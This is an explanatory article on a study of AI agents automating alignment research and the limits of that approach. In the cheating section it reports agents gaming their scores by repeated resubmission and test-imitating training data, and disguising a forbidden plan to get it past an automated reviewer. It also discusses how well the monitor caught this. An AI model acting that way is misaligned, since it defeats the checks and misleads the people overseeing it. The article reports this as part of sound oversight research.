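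Anthropic's results for deception depend heavily on which methods are compared. The agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

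A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, which is the arrangement critics of automated research worry about. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

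The trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest anyone has come to testing one step of the step-by-step plan. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 training examples. The step was small, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on a capability index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also working directly towards the audit that produced its 65% score, so that score may overstate how much the model's behaviour would improve elsewhere.

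### How far this is from the hard part

Chen, Wen and Kirchner present the same study on Anthropic's research blog under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which is important because people had already decided which faults mattered and found ways to measure them. In Carlsmith's terms, the agents were doing number-go-up research. The researchers chose such tasks partly for safety, and cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher is more dangerous where flawed human judgement could let its mistakes through.

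Chen and colleagues expect two difficulties as the method moves towards harder problems. Some faults will have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Others may appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make each attempt at a fix slower to test. One chip can run 150 half-hour attempts in about three days, but if each attempt took two days, the same search would take 300 days. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are usually easier to measure.

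Still, the results support the first part of Carlsmith's plan. He wanted to automate the research that people can check, then use it to improve their judgement of the rest. Agents can now do some of that checkable research cheaply. The August experiment didn't test the second part, because no agent had to decide what a result implied about a much stronger system.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test something closer to that. Researchers could give an agent the early notes, code and meeting records from a finished project that is too recent to be in the model's training data. The agent would continue the project, and the researchers would compare its conclusions with the human team's. Another team could have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers and see which mistakes reviewers miss, even with AI help. Both exercises would test judgement on problems where somebody already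 knows the answer.
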